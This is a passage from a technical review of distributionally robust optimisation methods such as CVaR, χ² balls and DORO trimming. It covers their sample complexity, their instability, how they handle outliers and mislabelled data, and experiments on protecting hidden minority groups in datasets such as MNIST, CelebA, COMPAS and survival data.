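| Infinite (CVaR) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much | 0.0005 |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much | 0.056 |
| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much | 0.11 |
| 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | 1/log n | exponentially more | 0.23 |

These are again worst cases. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the robust objective is smooth enough around its minimum, the fitted parameters converge at the ordinary rate and are approximately normal in large samples, so a modeller can compute confidence intervals for them.

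*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) gives a more general account. A φ-divergence is the average of some function φ of the likelihood ratio L. The statistical error depends on φ(L)/L for large L, which is roughly how much of the divergence limit is used by moving one unit of probability onto a rare event. For CVaR, φ is infinite above L = 1/α₀, so the worst distribution can't make any event more than 1/α₀ times as likely. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, φ(L)/L grows only like log L, and the number of examples needed for an accuracy of ε grows exponentially with 1/ε.

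For total variation and Hellinger distance, φ(L)/L stays bounded as L grows. The worst-case distribution can then put a fixed amount of extra probability on an event of any positive probability p. A sample of up to 1/(2p) examples misses that event at least half the time, so no sample size is large enough for every distribution. This is a strong reason to prefer CVaR or the χ² divergence for protecting hidden groups with limited data.

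For classifiers, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, work out how the requirement depends on the radius ρ when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With the χ² divergence, coming within ε of the best robust error takes on the order of

max(1, ρ)·(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, another measure of flexibility. Protecting groups down to 5% means ρ = 9.5, or roughly ten times the data that ordinary classification needs. Earlier bounds grew without limit as ρ approached 0, although the problem becomes ordinary classification there. This one approaches the ordinary requirement.

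The increase is larger if some classifier makes no mistakes. Ordinary learning then takes on the order of 1/ε examples, but the χ² version takes on the order of ρ/ε² once ρ exceeds ε, because a tiny ordinary error rate becomes a much larger robust error. To keep the robust error below 5% while protecting groups as small as 5% of the population, a classifier must have an ordinary error rate below about 0.013%. With this loss, the classifier with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest robust error, so ordinary ERM achieves both sample sizes up to logarithmic factors.

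### An unstable threshold

Unlike ERM, CVaR requires estimating a threshold, η. Mulumudi and colleagues split the error of the estimated CVaR into the error of the tail average at the true threshold and a remainder from misestimating the threshold. The remainder is usually small because the CVaR formula changes little with η near its minimum. If losses have positive density around the threshold, the remainder is of order log n/n, well below the tail-average error. If few losses lie near the threshold, the remainder can approach √(log n/n), which is comparable to the tail-average error for bounded losses.

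The threshold η is also unstable when few losses lie near it. Mulumudi and colleagues measure how many do by taking the share of losses within a distance r of η, divided by r, as r goes to zero. If this ratio stays above some m₀ > 0, a small change of size δ in the distribution moves the threshold by at most a constant times δ/m₀. If the ratio goes to zero, an arbitrarily small change can move the threshold by a fixed amount. For example, let α₀ = 0.1 and suppose 9.9% of losses are 1 and the rest are 0. If the share of losses equal to 1 rises to 10.1%, the threshold jumps from 0 to 1, but the CVaR rises only from 0.99 to 1.

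It is less clear whether the learned model jumps too. As the ratio goes to zero, the threshold's sensitivity to a contaminated example grows without limit, and so does the proof's upper bound on the model's sensitivity. The share of contamination that the model is guaranteed to withstand therefore shrinks to zero. But this share is only a lower bound on the model's stability, so a bound of zero does not prove that the model moves. Moving η across a gap that contains no losses, such as the one between 8 and 9 in the ten-loss example, does not change any example's weight.

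A learned model can be unstable even when its estimated objective is accurate. With users again at −1 and +1, the absolute loss |θ − Z| and α₀ = 0.2, CVaR training selects θ = −1 if the minority at +1 makes up less than 10% of the sample. Above 10%, it selects θ = 0 and the threshold jumps from 0 to 1. If the true minority share is 10.2%, θ = 0 is optimal, but about 40% of samples of 1,000 users give −1. Choosing −1 instead of 0 raises the true CVaR only from 1 to 1.02, even though it doubles the minority's loss from 1 to 2. ERM would be stable here, but only because it nearly always selects −1.

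Heavy tails also cause instability. For losses with a finite p-th moment, where p is between 1 and 2, Mulumudi and colleagues construct a choice between two models in which changing one observation can reverse the decision. This happens with probability at least of order n^(1−p), up to logarithmic factors, even though one model is strictly better in the population. Ordinary averages have much the same weakness, although the paper presents the result as a contrast with ERM. A single loss of size n shifts an average by 1, and the chance of seeing one among n draws from such a distribution is also about n^(1−p). CVaR makes this worse by a factor that depends on α₀, because a loss of size α₀n is enough to cause the same shift. At α₀ = 0.05 and p = 1.5, a loss of that size is about 90 times as likely as one of size n.

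### A fixed radius and a shrinking radius

Setting the χ² radius r in proportion to 1/n guards against sampling error and makes the robust value an upper confidence limit for the average loss. For example, r = 2.7/n gives about 95% confidence in large samples. At n = 10,000, r is 0.00027, and the smallest subpopulation it protects makes up 99.97% of the data. Protecting a 10% group requires r = 9, whatever the sample size.

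As the sample size n grows, the robust value converges to the population average if the radius shrinks with n. If the radius is fixed, the robust value converges to the worst case over the whole ball, which stays above the average unless all losses are equal. An experiment with a shrinking radius therefore provides evidence about overfitting but little evidence about hidden minorities.

A modeller can combine the two by fixing α₀ to protect a minority and adding a small radius for sampling error. Gotoh and colleagues calculate that, when the threshold is unique, a small χ² ball of radius r around the data adds approximately √r times the standard deviation of (ℓ − η)₊/α₀ to CVaR. The margin therefore reflects the spread of losses above the threshold instead of across the whole population. With n = 10,000, α₀ = 0.01 and a loss of 1 for 0.5% of the examples, the estimated CVaR is 0.5 and r =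 2.7/n adds about 0.12. With α₀ = 0.2 and a loss of 1 for 10% of the examples, the estimate is again 0.5, but the same radius adds only about 0.025.

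## When the worst subpopulation is noise: counterexamples and repairs

More data brings the estimated worst-case loss closer to its true value, but the true value can be misleading. The worst subpopulation may consist mainly of people with unlucky outcomes or of examples with wrong labels. In classification, it may be the set of all misclassified examples. Training on such a subpopulation can leave a real minority no better off than ERM does, and sometimes worse off.

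### Unlucky outcomes in the majority

Duchi and colleagues give an example with a 15% minority. The input X is uniform on [0, 1] in the majority and on [−1, 0] in the minority. The outcome is |X| in the minority and |X| plus standard normal noise in the majority. The model predicts θX, and its loss is the absolute error. A slope of θ = 1 is best for the majority, while θ = −1 would fit the minority perfectly.

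At θ = 1, the minority's average loss is 1 and the majority's is 0.80, all of it due to noise. Duchi and colleagues give θ = 1 as the ERM solution. The exact minimiser of the average loss is about θ = 0.66, because the minority still has some influence on the line. The table compares it with the exact solutions for the two worst cases at α₀ = 0.15.

| Objective | Best slope | Minority's average loss | Majority's average loss | Value of the objective |
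|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Joint worst case | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Covariate-based worst case | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Joint robust training leaves the minority slightly worse off than ERM. The loss threshold at its solution is about 1.46. About 85% of the minority have losses below this threshold and therefore have no influence on training. Majority members with large noise make up about 85% of the tail, and no slope can predict their noise. The objective's value, 1.86, is more than twice either group's average loss.

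The covariate-based worst case is the tail average of the expected losses E[ℓ | X], so noise no longer affects who is in the tail. Minority members make up a third of the tail, and the rest are majority members with inputs near 1, where the flatter line fits worst. As α₀ approaches 0, the best slope falls to about 0.10, the value that minimises the largest expected loss over all inputs.

### Estimating the expected loss at each input

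When each input has several outcomes, such as labels from different annotators for the same photograph, the expected loss at each input is easy to estimate by averaging its losses. The objective is then the CVaR of these averages. With n inputs, m outcomes for each and losses between 0 and M, Duchi and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order (M/α₀)/√min(m, n). Both m and n must be large for this bound to be small. With 10,000 inputs and four labels each, adding more inputs would not improve it.

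If each input has only one observed outcome, replacing the expected loss with the observed loss gives the joint objective again. Suppose the loss at some input is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and η = 1. The expected loss is 1, so this input should contribute no excess over η, but the individual losses have an average excess of 0.5.

Duchi and colleagues start from an identity that needs only one outcome per input:

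E[(E[ℓ | X] − η)₊] = sup { E[h(X)(ℓ − η)] : h(x) between 0 and 1 }.

The best h is 1 at inputs whose expected loss exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. But if no input in the dataset repeats, an unrestricted h can be 1 exactly where the observed loss exceeds η, which again gives the joint objective. The estimator therefore has to prevent h from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

Such a restriction makes sense if the expected loss also changes gradually, so Duchi and colleagues assume that it changes at a bounded rate as the input changes. This isn't quite enough, because the ideal h still jumps from 0 to 1 where the expected loss crosses η. They remove the jump by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss,

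(1/α₀)·(E[(E[ℓ | X] − η)₊^p])^(1/p) + η, for p above 1 and at most 2.

For this bound, h is proportional to (E[ℓ | X] − η)₊^(p−1), which rises continuously from zero at the threshold. At p = 2, h is proportional to the excess over η, like the weights in the second-moment objective. The coefficient 1/α₀ is larger than necessary at p = 2, since α₀^(−1/2) would be enough. With α₀ = 0.15, the larger coefficient makes the bound cover groups as small as α₀² = 2.25%.

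In the fitted version, loss can move between examples with a penalty that grows with the distance between their inputs, and only the loss that remains above η counts. A high loss surrounded by low ones can therefore spread to its neighbours with little penalty, while a cluster of high losses stays high. The assumed rate of change, L, sets the size of the penalty: L = 0 gives ERM, and a very large L gives the joint worst case. The problem is convex if the loss is, but it has a variable for every ordered pair of examples, so 10,000 examples require 100 million variables.

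Duchi and colleagues chose this restriction on h after comparing three candidates on simulated data. It was the only one that still gave reasonable results when they trained at α₀ = 0.15 and tested on the worst 5%. They report that it also typically helped unseen subpopulations in real datasets.

### A slow rate and a faster one

With d input variables, the fitted model approaches the best value of the upper bound at a rate of n^(−(p−1)/(d+1)). For p = 2 and d = 9, this is n^(−1/10), so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data. For p = 1.5, it takes about a million times as much. A smaller p makes the bound closer to the true worst-case loss but harder to estimate.

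The slow rate describes how close the model comes to the best one available. Duchi and colleagues also show that the estimated objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, up to an error of order n^(−1/4), regardless of the number of inputs. Halving that error takes 16 times as much data. They suggest this bound is why the method does well in practice even with many inputs.

### Groups that differ in unrecorded ways

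The covariate-based worst case assumes that people with the same inputs have the same expected loss, whichever group they belong to. The 90/10 mixture has no inputs, so under this assumption everyone has the same expected loss. The covariate-based worst case then equals the average loss, and robust training gives the ERM guess of −0.8, while the joint version at α₀ = 0.2 moves the guess to 0. Averaging over outcomes removes the protection here because the groups differ only in their outcomes.

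Recidivism prediction has a similar problem. Duchi and colleagues consider a model that uses the type of crime to predict reoffending. Income and location also affect reoffending and may differ by race, so people with the same recorded crime can have different risks. To allow for such an unrecorded variable C, they assume that knowing it would change the expected loss at any input by at most δ:

|E[ℓ | X, C] − E[ℓ | X]| ≤ δ.

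Therefore, if a subpopulation defined jointly by X and C has a share of at least α₀, its average loss is at most the covariate-based worst case plus δ. For the ERM guess in the 90/10 mixture, the average loss is 0.36 overall and 3.24 for the minority, so δ must be at least 2.88, and the bound is exact at that value.

Their estimator builds δ into training. At δ = 0 it is the covariate-based method, and as δ grows it approaches the joint one. In simulations, allowing for more confounding generally lowered the worst-case loss when the unrecorded variable C had a strong effect. However, δ cannot be estimated from the data because C is missing from them.

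A modeller can also restrict which subpopulations are protected. For example, many popular image datasets contain mostly pictures from western Europe and the United States, so a modeller might want uniform performance across locations only. The method then defines subpopulations by location and averages the loss over everything else.

### When the loss only counts mistakes

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the tail fills with mistakes before it includes any correct answers. With an overall error rate e, this gives

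CVaR = min(1, e/α₀).

CVaR therefore gives no information beyond the error rate. Among classifiers with e below α₀, the one with the fewest mistakes has the lowest CVaR, and every classifier with e at or above α₀ has a CVaR of 1.

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and α₀ = 0.1. Classifier A misclassifies 40% of the minority and no one else, so its overall error is 4%. Classifier B misclassifies 5% of each group. CVaR is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so minimising CVaR selects A, even though A's worst-group error is eight times as high.

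Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already proved a similar result for a general class of divergence balls, including the χ² ball. As long as the robust error is below 1, it ranks any two classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error. This is because there are only two possible losses, so the worst case depends only on how many examples have each. Tuning a model by its robust error on validation data is therefore the same as tuning it for accuracy.

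### Does a smoother training loss help?

In practice, developers train classifiers on a surrogate such as the logarithmic loss. Hu and colleagues prove two results that limit how much using a surrogate helps. The first assumes a known distribution and a model class containing every possible function. Under these assumptions, for common surrogates, at least one robust solution makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier. Every robust solution agrees with that classifier wherever the worst-case distribution puts weight.

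The second result covers finite data and ordinary models, including neural networks, that output a single score. Any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, whose gradient is the original gradient times a nondecreasing function of the loss. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. Since steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers, Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training does more harm than good in classification.

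The theorems don't fully support that conclusion. A steeper loss can still favour a minority if the model can't fit everyone, and the surrogate bounds group errors. In binary classification, a mistake has a logarithmic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. A group's error rate is therefore at most W(θ)/0.69, which is informative if W(θ) is below 0.69.

Hu and colleagues made 12 comparisons between robust training and ERM, using linear classifiers on eight datasets and a Kullback–Leibler ball as the robust set. Robust training had a higher average error in all 12. They also measured the worst-case error when only the proportions of known classes or subcategories could change. Robust training did worse than ERM on this measure in nine comparisons, the same in one and better in two.

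Their repair requires all examples in a category to change weight together, with the user supplying the categories. This reduced the worst-case error relative to ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On one letter-recognition task, the error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. But the method loses the main advantage of the label-free approach, because someone has to decide which categories matter and label the training data with them.

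### Randomised classifiers

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem without labels by choosing a classifier at random for each prediction. An example's expected loss can then be any number between 0 and 1, so CVaR no longer depends only on the error rate.

In their example, five classifiers each have an error rate of 10%, and no two misclassify the same example. At α₀ = 0.1, each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1. Choosing one of the five at random gives half the examples an expected loss of 0.2 and the rest a loss of 0, so CVaR falls to 0.2 while the average error stays at 10%. Zhai and colleagues prove that at equal average error, a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one. But a majority vote of the five would make no mistakes in this example, so randomising isn't the best way to use them.

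To build such a classifier, they adapt boosting, which trains a sequence of models on reweighted data:

1. Train a model on the current example weights.
2. Raise the weights of examples that the models so far have often got wrong.
3. Repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. Choose the probability of using each model by minimising CVaR on validation data.

The last step is a linear programme. If every round produces a model with a weighted error of at most g, enough rounds bring the training CVaR to within any chosen distance of g. For 50,000 examples and a distance of 0.1, the theory requires at least 500 models. Zhai and colleagues trained 50 or 100 and found that progress slowed after about 30. By then, training had taken three to six times as long as ERM.

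The experiments used a recidivism dataset and three image datasets. When α₀ was large, the result was close to ERM, because nearly all the probability went to the first model. When α₀ was small, the randomised classifier had a much lower CVaR than ERM. Part of this gain came from giving up accuracy for the majority.

Zhai and colleagues point out that when decisions are randomised, a rejected credit-card applicant could keep applying until approved, a problem the CVaR figure doesn't show. If one of five equally likely models would approve the application, the applicant has an 89% chance of being approved within ten attempts. They also note that the classifier with the lowest CVaR doesn't necessarily have the lowest worst-group loss, so the method repairs the degenerate objective without ensuring that any particular group benefits.

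### Outliers and wrong labels

A corrupted example usually has a high loss under a good model, so robust training gives it more weight. If 1% of examples are mislabelled, they can make up 10% of the tail when α₀ = 0.1 and all of it when α₀ = 0.01.

In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues show the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples and measured accuracy in four overlapping groups, defined by race and sex. Both CVaR and χ² training did worse than ERM, on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down between passes over the data. The training and test losses fell steadily, which suggests the optimiser was working.

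The team then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, robust training became stable and performed well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM lost little accuracy, but both robust methods performed much worse and became unstable again.

The label-flipping test is good evidence that wrong labels harm robust training. The deletion test is harder to interpret because many of the deleted records could have been accurate. It removed a fifth of the data based on loss alone, and an accurate record can have high loss because some people reoffend, or don't, contrary to any reasonable prediction.

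### DORO: discard the top, then take the tail

DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It assumes that the training data are a mixture, with a share 1 − ε from the clean distribution and a share ε from an arbitrary outlier distribution. It minimises the lowest robust objective that could result from removing a share ε of the data. For a fixed model, this means removing the examples with the highest losses. Each training step works as follows:

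1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and discard the εn highest, rounded down.
3. Find the best threshold η for the remaining losses.
4. Take a gradient step on the CVaR or χ² objective at that threshold.

For the losses 1, 2, …, 10 with ε = 0.1 and α₀ = 0.2, DORO discards the loss of 10 and averages the worst fifth of the other nine. That fifth is 1.8 examples, so the objective is (9 + 0.8 × 8)/1.8 ≈ 8.56, compared with 9.5 for ordinary CVaR. The discarded example can return in a later step if its loss is no longer among the highest.

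Suppose E[ℓ²] is at most σ² on the clean data and ε is at least the true share of outliers. Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest CVaR version of the DORO objective has a clean-data CVaR within

(2σ/α₀)·√(ε/(1 − ε))

of the best possible. At ε = 0.01 and α₀ = 0.1, this is about 2σ, which is a weak guarantee. Stronger assumptions on the losses improve it, and if they lie between 0 and 1, the corresponding bound is about 0.10. The χ² version is more sensitive to contamination. With a bounded fourth moment, its error is of order ε^(1/4), compared with ε^(3/4) for CVaR. These orders are the best possible, but the theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Trimming can make the objective non-convex even when the loss is convex, and Zhai and colleagues say that the minimum is generally hard to find for neural networks.

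Trimming also weakens the guarantee for real groups. If every member of a 10% group has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, the CVaR version of DORO with ε = 0.01 and α₀ = 0.1 gives 0.91, less than the group's average loss of 1. The weaker guarantee is that no group's average loss exceeds the larger of three times the DORO objective and (3σ/α₀)·√(ε/(1 − ε)).

### Measured gains and the choice of model

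Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. Each dataset has 16 overlapping evaluation groups. The table gives mean test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
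| ERM | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| χ² | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| χ² with DORO | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

The largest gain is for CVaR on CelebA, where trimming recovers most of the lost average accuracy and raises worst-group accuracy by nearly six points. For χ² on the same dataset, worst-group accuracy barely changes and the average falls slightly. On COMPAS, all five methods have worst-group accuracies within two points of one another.

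DORO also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for χ². ERM was even steadier, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

All these results depend on group labels in the validation data, because Zhai and colleagues used those labels to choose α₀, ε and when to stop training. The α₀ they chose differed from the smallest group's share. In a separate test on CelebA with ε = 0.01, worst-group accuracy was highest at α₀ = 0.25, although the smallest group's share is about 0.008. At such a high α₀, the formal guarantee doesn't cover that group, and α₀ is just another setting to tune.

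Without group labels for choosing when to stop training, CVaR with DORO loses its advantage over ERM. Choosing the model with the highest average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 45.4% for CVaR with DORO and 45.8% for ERM. Choosing the model with the lowest validation CVaR gave 39.8% for CVaR with DORO and 44.8% for ERM. Zhai and colleagues leave open how to choose a model without group labels. They note that, by Hu and colleagues' theorem, no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy for every possible set of groups.

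### Later outlier-robust methods

The CVaR version of DORO averages losses between two quantiles, leaving out the easiest and hardest examples. Statisticians call this an interval CVaR. With squared error and no lower cut-off, it becomes least trimmed squares, a standard regression method that resists outliers. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) examines how the two cut-offs affect the estimator when some of the data are contaminated.

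In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) treat corrupted training data and later changes in the population as separate problems. They argue that a sound method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning if the population doesn't change, and to ordinary DRO if there are no outliers. Their algorithm replaces averages of input vectors with estimates that a few extreme examples can't move far. Its error is of order √ε even if an adversary inspects the data before choosing which examples to corrupt.

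The result applies to Wasserstein DRO, which considers distributions reachable by moving examples short distances. Li and colleagues chose it partly because CVaR and related objectives can amplify outliers. But as Duchi and colleagues point out, Wasserstein sets do not give guarantees for subpopulations, so the method does not solve the hidden-group problem.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends DORO's approach to models that predict the time until an event such as death. The standard Cox model compares each patient who dies with all the patients still under observation at that time, so its loss is not a sum of separate losses for each patient, and sorting and trimming no longer work directly.

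Kim and colleagues instead give every patient two weights. The first represents a cleaned dataset and can't exceed 1/(1 − ε) times the patient's original weight. The second represents the worst subpopulation and can't exceed 1/α₀ times the first. Training raises a patient's second weight where this increases the loss. If the second weight has reached its cap and raising it further would still increase the loss, training lowers the patient's first weight. The model then takes a gradient step on the full Cox loss. For losses that are sums over examples, the objective is the same as the CVaR version of DORO.

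In one simulation by Kim and colleagues, 90% of patients belonged to one group, 8% belonged to another, and 2% were outliers. They measured the C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model orders correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary Cox model reached about 0.55 in the worse-off group. The robust method was erratic without trimming, but reached about 0.70 with trimming at ε = 0.05.

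They also used two medical datasets, METABRIC (breast cancer) and FLC (survival in the general population), and corrupted the survival times of the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk. The results below are averages over ten runs for linear models tuned with one of the two rules. The Brier score measures the error in predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | METABRIC, worst-group C-index | METABRIC, Brier score | FLC, worst-group C-index | FLC, Brier score |
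|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised Cox | 0.501 | 0.176 | 0.618 | 0.100 |
| Outlier-robust Cox | 0.562 | 0.167 | 0.611 | 0.096 |
| χ² without trimming | 0.574 | 0.183 | 0.626 | 0.107 |
| Trimming and worst case | 0.613 | 0.184 | 0.631 | 0.119 |

The gain on METABRIC is substantial. On FLC, the improvement of 0.005 over χ² training is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.036, and the predicted probabilities are clearly worse. Unlike the main DORO experiments, these tests used no group labels for tuning, and Kim and colleagues instead chose the settings by tail loss on validation data. But they created the outliers by altering survival times, so the tests don't show how well the method handles natural errors, or patients whose unusual survival times are real.

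### An error or a person in a rare group

Zhai and colleagues' lower bound includes a case that no learning method can resolve. Suppose there are two candidate models. Model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the training examples and 0 on the rest, and model B has a loss of 0.5 on every example. The 1% could be real people or corrupted records, and the training data would be identical either way. At α₀ = 0.1, the true CVaR values are:

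| | CVaR of model A | CVaR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% are real people | 1 | 0.5 |
| The 1% are corrupted records | 0 | 0.5 |

Model B is better if the examples are real, and model A if they are errors. Any rule that picks one model from these data is wrong by 0.5 in one of the two cases, and more data of the same kind would not help. Ordinary CVaR training treats the examples as real and picks B, while DORO with ε = 0.01 discards them and picks A.

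The choice of ε is therefore partly a decision about which people to leave unprotected. If a group has a share of at most ε and the highest losses, DORO can remove all of it from training. On CelebA, the best setting for CVaR discarded two images from each batch of 400, or about 814 in a full pass over the training data, and the smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387 training images. Worst-group accuracy rose at this setting, so DORO probably did not discard most of that group, but Zhai and colleagues could measure that accuracy only because they had group labels. Without them, a modeller would need to inspect the discarded examples or have someone label them again.

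## Experiments with linear models

Linear models are a good early test of robust training because differences from ERM are fairly easy to interpret. The training problem is convex, so a poor result can't be due to the optimiser getting stuck at a suboptimal local minimum. When groups need different coefficients, a linear model can't fit them all, so it has to trade one group's loss against another's. These experiments can measure which groups gain or lose and how much average performance falls. The results do not show how a large neural network would behave, since it may fit every training example and leave almost no losses to reweight.

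### Simulated groups and two rules for tuning

Duchi and Namkoong simulated a regression with 1,000 training examples, two inputs and a hidden minority of 10%. Each group has its own linear relationship between inputs and outcome, with very little noise. They compared ERM with robust models from the Cressie–Read family at several values of k and the radius ρ. They also included an oracle with access to the group labels, which maximises the variance explained in the worse-explained group.

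ERM had the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss, while the oracle had a lower minority loss but a higher average loss. The robust models fell between them, and moderate settings lowered the minority loss while raising the average loss only slightly.

The minority's loss can at first be reduced with little increase in the average loss. Suppose that the fitted coefficients lie a fraction w of the way from the majority's true coefficients to the minority's. Up to a common factor, the loss in excess of the noise is then w² for the majority and (1 − w)² for the minority. ERM gives w = 0.1, where the minority's excess is 0.81 and the average excess is 0.09. Moving to w = 0.2 lowers the minority's excess to 0.64 and raises the average only to 0.10, because the average is nearly flat around its minimum. At w = 0.5, the minority's excess and the average are both 0.25, so later steps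 raise the average much more for the same reduction in the minority's loss.

A modeller without group labels can't see this trade-off and needs another way to choose k and ρ. Duchi and Namkoong's first rule builds substitute groups from the outcomes:

1. Sort the examples by outcome and cut them into five groups of equal size.
2. Hold out 20% of each group and combine the rest into one training set.
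3. Train a model for each candidate pair of k and ρ.
4. Choose the pair with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out sets.

In the two-group simulation, this rule chose a model that did better than ERM on the minority and almost as well on average. The low noise probably helped. With noisy outcomes, the top fifth would contain many examples whose outcomes were high by chance, and no model can predict those well, so the rule would have the same weakness as the joint worst case.

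The second rule needs a small extra dataset from a group on which models are known to do worse than average. The modeller picks the k and ρ with the lowest loss on that dataset. To test this rule, Duchi and Namkoong replaced the two groups with a continuum. Each example has a hidden value G between 0 and 1 that determines how the two sets of coefficients are mixed, and values near 0 are the rarest. The extra dataset had 100 examples with G = 0.5. The chosen model did well at G = 0 and gave up little average performance. They present this as a success for the rule even when the tuning data are far from the rare group.

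The test was easier than it looks. Under the stated density, G has a mean of 0.6, so ERM's coefficients correspond to G = 0.6. ERM's excess loss, in the same units as before, is 0.36 at G = 0 and 0.09 on average. The tuning data came from G = 0.5, where ERM does unusually well, with an excess loss of only 0.01. G = 0.5 is also the midpoint between the two extremes, so a model with the coefficients for that value minimises the worst loss over all values of G. That model has an excess loss of 0.25 at G = 0 and 0.10 on average. Tuning on data from G = 0.8 would have favoured ERM instead.

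The sorted-outcome rule also worked on the continuum, although it was somewhat conservative. Under either rule, the only formal guarantee is for distributions inside the divergence ball selected with that rule.

In another simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. They used ρ = 0.5 with k = 1.5, 2 and 4, and each setting covers subpopulations down to about half of the data. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust model, with k = 1.5, had the lowest average loss after a large rotation. The results for large rotations are weak evidence of useful learning, because a half turn reverses every relationship and a model that ignored its inputs would then beat one that had learned the training data well.

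### When α₀ is higher than the true share

Duchi and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong α₀. They extended their example of a 15% minority and a noisy majority to more inputs, and trained at α₀ = 0.3, twice the minority's true share. They measured the worst-case loss over subpopulations of many sizes. The covariate-based method averages out noise by comparing examples with similar inputs. At every size, its loss was at most 1.2 times that of an oracle that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses. ERM and joint robust training had substantially higher losses on small subpopulations.

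This is encouraging, but the error in α₀ was less severe than it looks, because the method's upper bound covers subpopulations down to α₀², which is 9% here. The 15% minority was therefore still within the guarantee. Only the evaluations on subpopulations below 9% tested the method outside that guarantee, and the experiment didn't test an α₀ that was too low.

The same simulations give some idea of how much data the covariate-based method needs. Despite the slow theoretical rate, 500 examples were enough for it to do substantially better than both alternatives on the worst 5% when there were up to 10 inputs. With 50 inputs, it needed more than about 1,000 examples to do better than both.

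The method also needs a value for the smoothness constant, L, but it beat joint training for values spanning several orders of magnitude. Duchi and colleagues chose L for the main comparisons using 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 outcomes each. That is far more data than the models had for training, and few real datasets contain more than one outcome for any input.

### Typed digits among handwritten ones

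Duchi and Namkoong ran a test on real images using MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They replaced between 0 and 10% of the training images with typed versions of the same digits. A small neural network turned each image into 4,509 features, and a linear classifier used those features to predict the digit. They trained only the linear classifier robustly, without using information about which images were typed.

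The robust classifier used the χ² divergence with ρ = 50, which covers subpopulations down to about 1% of the data. The table gives percentage error rates on typed test images, with ERM first and robust training second. Each column is for a different share of typed images in the training data.

| Test images | 0% typed | 0.1% typed | 0.17% typed | 1% typed | 1.67% typed | 10% typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
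| All typed digits | 17.35 / 16.78 | 12.14 / 10.40 | 11.05 / 9.48 | 6.01 / 5.18 | 5.07 / 3.82 | 2.10 / 0.61 |
| Digit 9 | 30.12 / 25.98 | 21.95 / 17.03 | 19.00 / 10.83 | 10.73 / 5.81 | 9.35 / 4.13 | 3.44 / 0.59 |
| Digit 6 | 35.63 / 38.39 | 21.06 / 14.27 | 19.69 / 12.80 | 7.97 / 7.97 | 6.59 / 5.91 | 1.77 / 0.39 |
| Digit 3 | 6.69 / 6.69 | 6.89 / 6.99 | 6.89 / 7.19 | 4.92 / 3.54 | 4.63 / 3.54 | 2.66 / 0.69 |

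Robust training lowered the overall error on typed digits at every share of typed images in the training data. Error fell most on hard digits, by about eight points for the digit 9 at a typed share of 0.17%. The easy digit 3 got slightly worse at shares of 0.1% and 0.17%. The digit 6 got nearly three points worse when the training data contained no typed images, and did not change at a share of 1%. With no typed images in training, the typed test set is not a subpopulation of the training data, so the theoretical guarantee does not apply.

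On handwritten digits, the error stayed below 1%, and robust training raised it by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points. When typed digits made up 10% of the mixture, their error fell by 1.49 points, which lowered the overall average error by about 0.15 points. The increase on handwritten digits raised the average by between 0.09 and 0.18 points. Robust training therefore shifted errors from typed to handwritten digits with almost no change in the average.

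In the table, increasing the number of typed images from 60 to 100 per digit (from 1% to 1.67%) lowered ERM's error from 6.01% to 5.07%. Robust training with only 60 per digit reached 5.18%, so the 400 extra images helped about as much as changing the objective. However, a modeller would know to collect them only after realising that typed digits were the problem.

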